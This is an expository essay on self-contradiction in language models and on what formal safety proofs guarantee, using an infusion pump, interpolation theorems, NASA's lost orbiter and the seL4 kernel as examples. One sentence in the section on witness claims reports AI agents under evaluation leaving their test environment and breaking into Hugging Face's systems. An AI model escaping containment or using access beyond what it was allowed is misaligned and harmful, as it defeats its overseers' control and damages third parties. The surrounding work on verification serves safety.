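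### Constraints in the output layer

Engineers can guarantee some coherence today by building it into the last layer of a network. The most common example is the softmax layer, which turns raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ into the probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_k}}.$$

The probabilities this layer outputs always sum to 1. A network that uses it to sort patients into three weight classes cannot return probabilities that sum to 1.03, however badly it was trained.

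Other constraints need other layers. Every severe reaction is a reaction, so the probability of "reaction" should never be lower than that of "severe reaction". A layer can ensure this by taking the larger of the two raw values as the probability of "reaction". To keep a rate at or below 6 mL per hour, a layer can return the smaller of 6 and the network's own value. To enforce any logical rule about several yes-or-no outputs, a layer can give zero probability to every combination that the rule forbids. With $n$ outputs there may be $2^n$ combinations, so this is practical only for rules that have a compact form.

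These guarantees hold for every input, including inputs unlike any in training, because they depend on the layer and not on what the network learned. But they cover only rules that someone has written down, and only outputs that pass through the layer together. A softmax layer ensures that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1 for one question, but the network can still give "yes" a probability of 0.7 for that question and 0.7 for its opposite when the two are asked separately.

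Another approach is to reward coherence during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes two such methods. LoCo-LMs adds a term to the loss that raises the probability that a language model's answers follow given logical rules. REPAIR estimates a ranking from a model's noisy comparisons between pairs of items, then uses comparisons that agree with the ranking as further training data. Such training can make contradictions rarer, even between answers to separate questions, but unlike a layer, it doesn't guarantee that any particular contradiction won't occur.

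### Testing without the right answers

Finding out how incoherent a language model is in practice therefore requires measurement. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported an early finding, known as the reversal curse, that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions in the direction "B is A".

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a general testing method. The tester picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way and checks whether the model's answers are related in that way too. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The method can therefore test forecasts about 2035, or the judgement of a chess program that no human can match.

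They wrote 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants and gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The negation check compares the probability of an event with that of its opposite, and the paraphrase check uses reworded versions of the same question. The monotonicity check uses questions about quantities that can move in only one direction over time, such as a world record. The last check uses Bayes' rule, which requires that $P(A \mid B)\,P(B)$ equal $P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. Each check has its own measure of violation from 0 to 1, and the table gives the share of cases above 0.2.

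| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and then answer both questions, its negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

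In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten checks and used a bookmaker's guaranteed profit as a common measure. They counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving probability 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 52% on questions from news articles. It failed fewer of the checks where one event implies another, 27% and 18% respectively.

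### Recent models

Andrews and Sarkar made the most thorough recent measurement of probabilistic coherence. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they showed fifteen models the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. Three cut-offs divide the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The models answered each question in a separate session, as they would if the questions came from different users.

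Their measure is the largest profit that a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. They prove that it equals

$$\ell_\infty(p) = \min_{\pi} \max_i \big| P_\pi(E_i) - p_i \big|,$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $E_i$ and $\pi$ runs over all probability distributions. In words, it is the smallest amount by which one would have to be willing to move the stated probabilities to make them coherent.

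In one case the model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. A bookmaker who stakes a third of a dollar on each narrow range and a third against the wide one is sure to make about 0.011 dollars, a third of the 0.0334 gap. Raising the two low probabilities by 0.011 each and lowering the high one by 0.011 would close the gap.

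The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the answers coherent would require moving probabilities by up to 0.2 percentage points on average for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 20 for Mistral. The smaller change would be harmless in many uses, but the larger one would not. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets out Dutch book tests for language-model agents that record only whether a violation occurs, on the ground that a bookmaker can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes. That is true of bets, but in a pump with a decision threshold at 0.5, the size of an error still affects how often it changes the decision.

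In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B only, Andrews and Sarkar found that coherence also depended heavily on how they asked the questions. Asking all 14 in a single query reduced the model's incoherence almost to zero. Adding a news headline about the company increased it, as did the irrelevant remark "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Some remarks increased it by up to an order of magnitude, and the largest increases came when the requester professed optimism or a gut feeling of "around 70%". Chance played little part, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. The model can evidently produce coherent probabilities when it is given all the questions at once, but users rarely ask that way.

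Other tests use plain logic. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) introduces a test set called ProbCT that covers negation, implication, mutual exclusion and transitivity. It checks, for example, whether a model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal also accepts that a golden retriever is a mammal. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites 350 logic questions so that the correct answer either stays the same or changes in a known way. The rewrites include negation, the passive voice and contraposition, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". The table compares accuracy on the original questions with consistency across each family of rewrites.

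| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy without reasoning, but the smaller model was far less consistent. Much of the inconsistency came from contraposition, where the smaller model was 72.4% consistent and the larger 93.8%, and almost none came from passive rewording.

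### Scale and reasoning time

Larger models tend to contradict themselves less. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo on all four forecasting checks, and GPT-5.4 did better than its small version. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests reasoning from rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly", and finds a similar pattern for negation. Most models that scored above 90% overall handled negation well, while weaker models varied widely.

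But the trend is uneven. GPT-4 had hardly improved on the Bayes' rule check, the most demanding of the four. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models on the stock questions, ahead of much newer systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. That ranking comes from one subject and one way of asking, and Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for their main experiments because it looked coherent in early trials on other data. Even so, the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that general progress in AI will remove incoherence by itself.

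The evidence on reasoning time is mixed too. High reasoning effort raised the consistency of GPT-5.4-mini by 25 percentage points but did not change that of GPT-5.4, and it lowered the accuracy of both. On rewrites of "all" and "some", it also lowered consistency, from 90.0% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Chess allows a cleaner test, because engineers can increase the amount of search without changing the rest of the program. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored chess positions without pawns, which should not affect who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program stronger than any human, changed its evaluation by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At that rate, each further reduction requires more search than the last, and failures do not reach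 zero. A method that deliberately looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures, so random positions may give too favourable a picture.

### Coherence and accuracy

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Ranking the fifteen models by coherence and by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation depends on which coherence rule is tested. Violations of the rule $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on news questions the models with fewer negation failures were,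 if anything, slightly less accurate.

These correlations do not imply that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini more coherent by wrapping it in a program that prompted it with related questions, adjusted its answers to remove the bookmaker's profit and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This reduced violations of the check the program used, but did not reliably reduce violations of other checks or improve the forecasts.

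Removing incoherence improves a set of forecasts as a whole, but it can make an individual forecast worse. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Whatever happens, its squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. Changing both answers to 0.5 reduces the total to 0.50. But if the event happens, the error on the event itself rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so a user who asked only about the event gets a worse forecast. A model can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question, though its forecasts would then be useless.

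### Agreement between domains

There is still no good measurement of cross-domain coherence in language models. The studies above compare rewordings of one question, or closely related events within one subject. The nearest evidence is from Andrews and Sarkar, who also asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. Adding questions that linked the stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day, raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 per dollar, more than the model's entire incoherence in the basic test. Part of that rise could come from the larger number of questions. When they kept the number fixed and only linked the questions more closely, incoherence still rose, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. This suggests that coherence gets worse as answers constrain one another more, but it is limited evidence about coherence across domains, because two stocks are much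 more alike than a pharmacology table and a patient record.

A test across domains is also harder to write. In the stock experiment, the definitions of the events determine every logical relation between them. For the pump, the tester would first have to supply the unit missing from the recorded weight.

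## What does a formal proof guarantee, and does it hold across domains?

A formal proof about a program can cover every case the program's mathematical model allows, even if there are infinitely many, whereas testing a language model always leaves some questions unasked. The infusion pump is a simple example of how this works and what a proof leaves out.

### A proof about every run of the pump

The pump's controller keeps track of two numbers, the rate $r$ and the limit $L$. It computes the limit from the recorded weight $w$ and the concentration $c$, both above zero, as $L = 0.1w/c$. It does three things:

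- When it starts, it computes $L$ and sets $r$ to 0.
- When a nurse requests a rate $q$, it sets $r$ to $q$ or $L$, whichever is smaller.
- When $w$ or $c$ changes, it computes the new $L$ and, in the same step, lowers $r$ to $L$ if $r$ is higher.

The specification is that $r \le L$ at all times. Nurses can press the buttons in any order and for any length of time, so there are infinitely many possible runs, and no finite list of tests can cover them all.

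An invariant can. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, write its three conditions as follows:

$$\mathit{Init} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}, \qquad \mathit{Inv} \land \mathit{Next} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}', \qquad \mathit{Inv} \Rightarrow P.$$

Here $\mathit{Init}$ describes the starting states, $\mathit{Next}$ a single step, $\mathit{Inv}'$ the invariant after that step, and $P$ the property the engineer wants. For the pump, $r \le L$ can serve as both the invariant and the property, which makes the last condition trivial. The invariant holds at the start because 0 is below any positive limit. It still holds after a request because the smaller of $q$ and $L$ never exceeds $L$, and after a change of weight or concentration because the controller lowers $r$ whenever the new limit is below it.

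Now suppose some run broke the invariant. There would be a first moment when it failed. That moment could not be the start, so the invariant would have held one step earlier and a single step would have broken it. We have just ruled that out, so no run of any length can take the rate above the limit.

Most proofs are harder, because the property an engineer wants is often not an invariant by itself. Suppose the engineers add a pause button, which saves the current rate as $s$ and sets $r$ to 0, and a resume button, which sets $r$ back to $s$. Resuming can then break the condition $r \le L$, because that condition puts no limit on $s$. The engineers need a stronger invariant, that both $r$ and $s$ are at most $L$, and they discover a bug when they try to prove it. If a nurse pauses the pump at 6 mL per hour, fits a syringe with twice the concentration and presses resume, the limit has fallen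 to 3 but the rate returns to 6. Testers would find this only if they tried those three actions in that order. The proof succeeds once the controller also lowers $s$ whenever the limit falls.

The proof remains valid when the record gives a patient's weight $w$ in pounds instead of kilograms, because none of its steps depends on what $w$ measures. If a nurse then requests the maximum dose, the patient gets 2.2 times the intended amount.

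Engineers can add a symbol $W$ for the patient's true weight in kilograms and try to prove that $r \le 0.1W/c$. This requires an extra premise, $w \le W$, which has to come from the people who keep the patient records because nothing in the controller's code supports it.

### When theories from two domains conflict

The pump's designers and the records department may each write down a consistent theory of their own domain. The logician Abraham Robinson's joint consistency theorem gives the exact condition under which the combined theory is consistent too. It applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". In the form given by ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, it concerns any two theories $T_1$ and $T_2$:

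$$T_1 \cup T_2 \text{ is inconsistent} \iff T_1 \vdash \varphi \text{ and } T_2 \vdash \neg\varphi \text{ for some shared } \varphi.$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". A shared sentence is one whose nonlogical symbols all occur in both theories. So two theories that are each consistent conflict exactly when one proves a shared sentence that the other refutes.

Suppose the records theory contains rules about files and admission dates, and proves that patient 17 weighs 132 kg. The ward's theory contains rules about beds and scales, and proves from the scale in the patient's bed that he weighs 60 kg. The two theories share only arithmetic, the names of patients and the word "weight", but this vocabulary is enough to state that "Patient 17 weighs more than 100 kg". The records theory proves this sentence and the ward's theory refutes it. By Robinson's theorem, whenever two theories conflict,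 there is a sentence in their shared vocabulary that one proves and the other refutes, even if the proofs involve terms they don't share, such as files and beds.

The reason is a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. If a sentence $A$ implies a sentence $B$, then there is a sentence $\theta$, called an interpolant, that uses only symbols found in both $A$ and $B$, such that $A$ implies $\theta$ and $\theta$ implies $B$. In an example from ten Cate and Comer, $A$ is "there is a cat, and every cat is big and green", and $B$ is "something big is a cat or a dog". One interpolant is "some cat is big", which uses neither "green" nor "dog".

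To derive Robinson's theorem from Craig's, suppose that $T_1$ and $T_2$ together lead to a contradiction. A proof has finitely many steps, so the contradiction depends on finitely many axioms. Let $A$ be the conjunction of those from $T_1$, and $B$ the conjunction of those from $T_2$. $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, so $A$ implies not-$B$, and Craig's theorem gives an interpolant $\theta$ in the shared vocabulary. $T_1$ proves $\theta$, because $A$ implies it. $T_2$ refutes $\theta$, because $\theta$ implies not-$B$ and $T_2$ proves $B$. Robinson's theorem came first, as Găină (2022) notes in *Robinson consistency in many-sorted hybrid first-order logics*, and logicians can derive either theorem from the other.

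Comparing three or more theories in pairs can miss an inconsistency among them. Suppose the pharmacy's rule is that patients with kidney disease get a half dose, the laboratory reports that patient 17 has kidney disease, and the pump's log records that he got a full dose. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. *Interpolative Fusions I* (2018) extends Craig's theorem to several theories with a shared vocabulary. If the theories are jointly inconsistent, then finitely many of them each prove some sentence in that vocabulary, and those sentences cannot all be true together.

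These theorems give cross-domain coherence an exact meaning for formal theories, but they do not rule out an overdose for patient 17 if his bed has no scale. In that case, the records theory proves that he weighs 132 kg, and the pump's theory contains only the rule that turns a weight into a limit. Neither theory refutes anything the other proves about weight, so the combined theory is consistent. Consistency depends only on the words, so it does not reveal that the two departments are using one word for two quantities.

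Using different words in the two theories would help. If the records theory uses "pounds" and the pump's theory uses "kilograms", the combined theory proves no limit for patient 17 until somebody adds the premise that a weight in pounds is 2.2 times the weight in kilograms. With that premise, the limit is 6. Without it, the engineers would notice that the pump cannot compute a limit, whereas they might not notice a wrong one.

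Even when a conflict exists, the sentence that expresses it, called an interpolant, may be hard to find. ten Cate and Comer cite a proof that no computable function of the lengths of $A$ and $B$ bounds the length of the shortest interpolant. Craig's theorem also fails if we consider only finite structures, such as databases. Engineers often use more restricted languages, in which a program can decide whether one sentence implies another. A program can then also compute an interpolant, but for some of these languages the interpolant may be expressible only in full first-order logic.

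### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost a spacecraft because of a mismatch much like the pump's. The Mars Climate Orbiter, launched in December 1998, carried flywheels that controlled its orientation. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel made the flywheels spin faster, and the orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so software on the ground recorded the size of each push in a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for this file required newton-seconds, but the software supplied pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated each push by that factor.

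The errors built up during the journey, partly because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above the surface of Mars. Later calculations with corrected figures gave 57 km, below the 80 km minimum that the orbiter could survive. It disappeared behind the planet on 23 September 1999, and nobody heard from it again.

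Like the pump's 132, the numbers in the file contradicted nothing by themselves. Suppose that one firing gave a push of 44.5 newton-seconds and the file recorded it as 10. The navigators' theory would then imply 10 newton-seconds, while a formal theory of the ground software that included units would imply 44.5. The software's theory would prove the shared sentence "The push was above 20 newton-seconds", and the navigators' theory would refute it. Unlike the hospital in the pump example, NASA had written down the required unit, so engineers could have tried to prove that the software met its specification. They would have failed, and so found the error, if they had given the right unit for the thruster manufacturer's data. That unit is a premise about the world, which they could also have got wrong.

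Other evidence did conflict with the file. The navigators began using it in April 1999, and within a week they saw that something was wrong with its data. The orbiter's own software used the correct units and sent its figures to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have revealed the problem. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) blamed the loss on a verification process that did not confirm that the software met its requirements. Similarly, a formal contradiction could have saved the orbiter only if somebody had looked for it and acted on it.

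### Joining proofs of separate parts

Large systems are hard to prove safe as a whole. Two parts with 20 bits of memory each have about a million states apiece, but together they can have $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Engineers can instead prove something about each part and join the proofs, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation $\langle A\rangle M\langle P\rangle$ for the claim that any system that contains the part $M$ and satisfies the assumption $A$ also has the property $P$. The simplest rule for a system with two parts is

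$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle}.$$

If $M_1$ ensures $P$ under the assumption $A$, and $M_2$ ensures $A$ without assuming anything, then the two running together satisfy $P$. For the pump, $M_1$ is the controller and $M_2$ is the records system. $A$ is the assumption that the stored weight is no more than the patient's true weight in kilograms, and $P$ is the limit on the true dose, $r \le 0.1W/c$. The pump's engineers can prove that the controller ensures $P$ under $A$. The records department has to prove that the records system ensures $A$, which it cannot do if the system stores pounds.

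If nobody proves that claim, the proof about the controller guarantees nothing to the patient. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a method for computing with pairs of assumptions and guarantees, known as contracts, makes this easy to see. Let $A$ be the set of behaviours in which a contract's assumption holds, and $G$ the set in which its guarantee holds. Merging two contracts for the same part gives

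$$\big(A \cap A',\; (G \cap G') \cup \neg A \cup \neg A'\big).$$

The merged contract assumes everything that either contract assumed. If any of those assumptions fails, the contract permits any behaviour, so a controller that assumes its input is in kilograms still meets its contract when the input is in another unit and it delivers 13.2 mL per hour.

The method therefore works only if every assumption that one part makes is guaranteed by another, and the symbols at their interface mean the same on both sides. Craig's theorem can help engineers find the right condition for an interface. In an example from ten Cate and Comer, a program takes a number divisible by 3, adds 1 and then adds 2. To prove that the result is divisible by 3, engineers can split the program between the two additions, where the number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. This condition is an interpolant, and it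 refers only to the number that passes from the first half to the second.

Two proofs that each assume the other's conclusion may not guarantee either one. Suppose two pumps feed the same vein and each should stay at or below 3 mL per hour. Each manufacturer proves that its pump stays within 3 if the other one does. Both pumps could still run at 5 without contradicting either proof, because each proof applies only if the other pump stays within 3. The simple rule above does not allow such circular reasoning. In a sound version, both pumps start at zero, and each manufacturer proves that its pump stays within 3 at the next step if the other has stayed within 3 up to now. Neither pump can then be the first to exceed its limit, so neither ever does.

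Finding suitable contracts is much harder than using supplied ones, especially in circular cases, according to *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020). Dardik and Kang use contracts to find invariants. They observe that invariants for large systems are complicated mainly because every step of every part must preserve them. So they look for a separate invariant for each part, under that part's assumptions. Joining these with "and" gives an invariant for the whole system. They tested the method on two protocols for keeping databases in agreement. One was a design used at the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method could handle, and their method found an invariant for it with some human help.

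### What no algorithm or theory can settle

Proofs also depend on the theory in which engineers write them. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. This matters for safety because an inconsistent theory can prove any statement, including that an unsafe pump is safe.

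Kang and Kim show that a safety proof, too, requires only that its theory be consistent. Suppose a theory $T$ proves that a controller never exceeds its limit, but the controller's model does exceed it after a thousand steps of some run. $T$ contains enough arithmetic to compute each step of that run and prove that the violation occurs. $T$ would then prove both a claim and its negation. So if $T$ is consistent, any controller it proves safe is safe within the model.

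A stronger theory can prove that $T$ is consistent, but then we have to trust the stronger theory. In practice this is a minor problem. A proof of $T$'s consistency within $T$ would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too. Kang and Kim also point out that every proof in $T$ relies on the same assumption, that $T$ is consistent, and that mathematicians have studied such assumptions for a century. Without proofs, engineers have to make a new assumption about the safety of each new program.

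Alan Turing proved another limit in 1936, usually stated in terms of whether programs halt. Suppose a program $H$ could determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$ itself, then loops forever if $H$ predicts that $D$ will stop, and stops if $H$ predicts that it won't. Either way $H$ is wrong about $D$, so $H$ cannot exist. Logicians say that halting is undecidable. Henry Rice later generalised the result to any property that concerns only what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

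Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, whereas an overdose is an event during a run, so Kang and Kim prove directly from Turing's theorem that safety is undecidable. For the pump, any computation can be built into a controller that carries it out with the rate at 0, then sets the rate to 500 mL per hour if the computation finishes. The controller is unsafe exactly when the computation halts, so an algorithm that could sort all controllers into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem.

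Engineers can still prove a particular controller safe, as the pump proof shows. Turing's theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but engineers need an answer only for the programs they mean to use, and they can choose programs that are easy to analyse. For the pump, each condition on the invariant is a statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, and Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement of that kind. Some arguments that nobody could guarantee the safety of a general AI start from undecidability. They need further premises, because undecidability alone does not rule out a safety proof for a particular system.

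Some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory $T$. For example, a pump could search for a contradiction in $T$ while it is idle, and set the rate to 500 if it finds one. If $T$ is consistent, the search never succeeds and the pump is safe. But a proof in $T$ that the pump is safe would also prove that $T$ is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Engineers can solve this by changing the program so that every rate passes through the step that takes the smaller of the request and the limit. They can then prove the pump safe without knowing whether the search will succeed. Kang and Kim therefore recommend building systems that contain AI agents so that a safety proof exists before deployment, instead of building them first and looking for a proof afterwards.

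Checking consistency can take too long even when an algorithm exists. In propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or" and "not", this check is called the satisfiability problem, and 300 yes-or-no facts allow about $10^{90}$ combinations. A computer can quickly verify a given combination that makes every sentence true, but showing that none exists may take an enormous proof. For example, 101 patients clearly cannot each have their own bed in a ward of 100 beds. Yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, in a widely used proof method called resolution, the shortest refutation of such statements grows exponentially with the number of beds. Modern solvers still handle many industrial problems with millions of variables, but there is no guarantee that they will handle a new one.

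Engineers can avoid much of this checking by using definitions instead of new axioms. If they define the limit as an abbreviation for $0.1w/c$, the definition cannot introduce a contradiction, because replacing the abbreviation with $0.1w/c$ throughout a proof would show that any contradiction was already in the original theory. Likewise, if pharmacologists, device engineers and records staff define all their terms within one base theory, what they prove is consistent across the three domains as long as the base theory is consistent. Training on examples does not provide this guarantee of coherence. But a patient's weight has to be observed rather than defined, and adding weights, diagnoses or other observations as premises can introduce contradictions.

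### Claims about every case and claims that need one witness

Kang and Kim trace many of these limits to the distinction between $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$ claims. Suppose a program can check whether $w$ is an answer to the problem $a$, written $R(a,w)$. A claim that some $w$ satisfies $R(a,w)$ is $\Sigma_1$, and one such $w$, called a witness, is enough to establish it. A claim that every $w$ satisfies $R(a,w)$, or that none does, is $\Pi_1$, and no single $w$ can establish it.

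| One witness establishes it | It covers every case |
|---|---|
| This controller can exceed its limit | This controller never exceeds its limit |
| This sentence has a proof | This sentence has no proof |
| These two theories conflict | These two theories do not conflict |

A search can confirm any true claim that something exists, but failing to find something does not confirm that it doesn't exist. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment, which OpenAI had tested and validated, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim wrote their preprint after this incident and contrast it with the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with formal proofs. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem has a proof needs only one, and a machine can check it no matter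 how the AI found it. A security engineer needs to know that no attack exists, and a long series of failed attacks does not establish that.

Kang and Kim prove that AI models cannot overcome undecidability, however good they become at suggesting attacks and proofs, which they already do much better than before. In the system they study, a "statistical proposer", such as a language model, suggests candidates and a "deductive verifier" checks each one. The system returns "yes" as soon as a candidate passes, and "no" if it reaches a computable limit on the number of tries. A "yes" is always right, but if the problem is undecidable, the system wrongly returns "no" in infinitely many cases.

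If the system were wrong in only finitely many cases, a programmer could put the correct answers to those cases in a table and make the system check it first. The resulting algorithm would always be right, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable. This argument requires only that the proposer be a program that always returns a candidate, so it applies equally to a list of all candidates in order and to a model trained on every proof ever written. Without a limit on tries, the system never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever when no answer exists.

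Better models can still be useful for safety despite this result. The infinitely many errors might all concern programs that nobody would ever write. Safety is a claim about every case, but a single proof can cover them all and a machine can check it, so a model that is better at finding proofs can establish the safety of more programs. Engineers could search for both an attack and a safety proof, and finding either would settle whether the program is safe. If they found neither, the question would stay open, because failing to find an attack does not prove that the program is safe.

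### Where the risk remains after a proof

A deployed system may still cause harm after a verifier has accepted a proof that its program is safe. Kang and Kim attribute the remaining risk to the verifier, the theory, the definitions, and the fit between the model and the world.

The verifier is a program that might accept something that is not a proof. The claim that it accepts only proofs covers infinitely many cases, just like the claim that the pump is safe. In 2026, the developers of the proof assistant Lean fixed several errors that could let it accept invalid proofs. Engineers can reduce the risk by checking proofs with a second, independent verifier, by proving the verifier correct in another theory, or by keeping the verifier's kernel small enough for people to read.

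The theory might be inconsistent. This is very unlikely for the standard axioms of arithmetic. The greater danger comes from axioms that engineers add themselves, as in the example of the 100 pumps with one faulty motor.

The definitions might not express what people mean. A pump that never delivers any drug meets the specification $r \le L$. So does one that stays within its limit while a second pump gives the patient the same drug. A verifier cannot detect such mistakes because it checks only whether the program meets the specification as written. People have to read the specification and judge whether it is the one they want.

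The model might not fit the world. Someone has to state what each symbol stands for, for example that $w$ is the patient's weight in kilograms and $r$ is the rate at which the drug reaches the vein. Kang and Kim call this statement the schema. Within the formal system it is a definition, so no proof can show it to be wrong. People can find errors in it only by comparing the model with the actual device and patient, for example by measuring the flow from the pump or weighing the patient. A single verifier, theory and library of definitions can serve many proofs, but engineers have to test the fit separately for each system they deploy.

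The fit between model and world is also the broadest of the four, because it covers the compiler that translated the controller's code, the chip that runs it, the motor, and the nurse who typed in the weight. Engineers can narrow the gap by extending the model to some of these, such as the compiled code or the motor, but each extension needs further premises about the parts it adds.

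## Where have formal guarantees been achieved, and what went wrong outside the proof?

Engineers have proved the correctness of programs far larger than the infusion pump's controller, including an operating-system kernel, a compiler and the safety software of a driverless metro. Others have since tested several of them hard, so we can see which errors the proofs prevented and where errors remained.

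### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so an error in it can crash or expose every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps this privileged part small by leaving tasks such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the microkernel's C code meets its specification.

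They wrote the specification at two levels. The abstract one states what each request to the kernel should do, and the detailed one adds all the data structures. They then used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that the detailed version refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the detailed version. To see what this means, let $R$ relate an abstract state $\sigma$ to a concrete state $s$ when both describe the same situation. The abstract state might contain a queue of programs waiting to run, for instance, where the C code has a chain of memory addresses. $R$ then requires the chain to lead through the same programs in the same order. One version refines another if every step it can take matches a step that the more abstract version allows:

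$$(\sigma,s)\in R \;\land\; s \to s' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma'\,\big(\sigma \to \sigma' \;\land\; (\sigma',s')\in R\big).$$

Like the conditions on the pump's invariant, this condition concerns a single step but covers runs of any length. Klein and colleagues put no restrictions on the programs that send requests to the kernel, so the result holds for malicious programs too. If their assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes or loops forever, and no malformed request can take it over.

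The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and methods that later projects could reuse. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each of the 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could build and prove a similar kernel in 8 person-years, compared with a standard estimate of 4 for writing one without a proof.

Much of the work went into more than 150 invariants, because every kernel operation has to preserve all of them. The effort a change required therefore depended less on its size than on how many invariants it affected. One new request took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify. A set of larger features, including interrupts, took several person-months to build and up to two person-years to verify.

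Student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors, but one was a mismatch of conventions, like the pump's confusion of pounds and kilograms. The chip that manages interrupts returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel checked for 255, but in one place the programmers had checked for zero. The proof exposed the mistake because it had to cover both the chip's convention and the code that relied on it.

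To verify the seL4 kernel, Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. They also left out 1,200 lines of startup code, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 lines of C as verified. The group later removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the compiled code does what the C code means, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about what each program may access.

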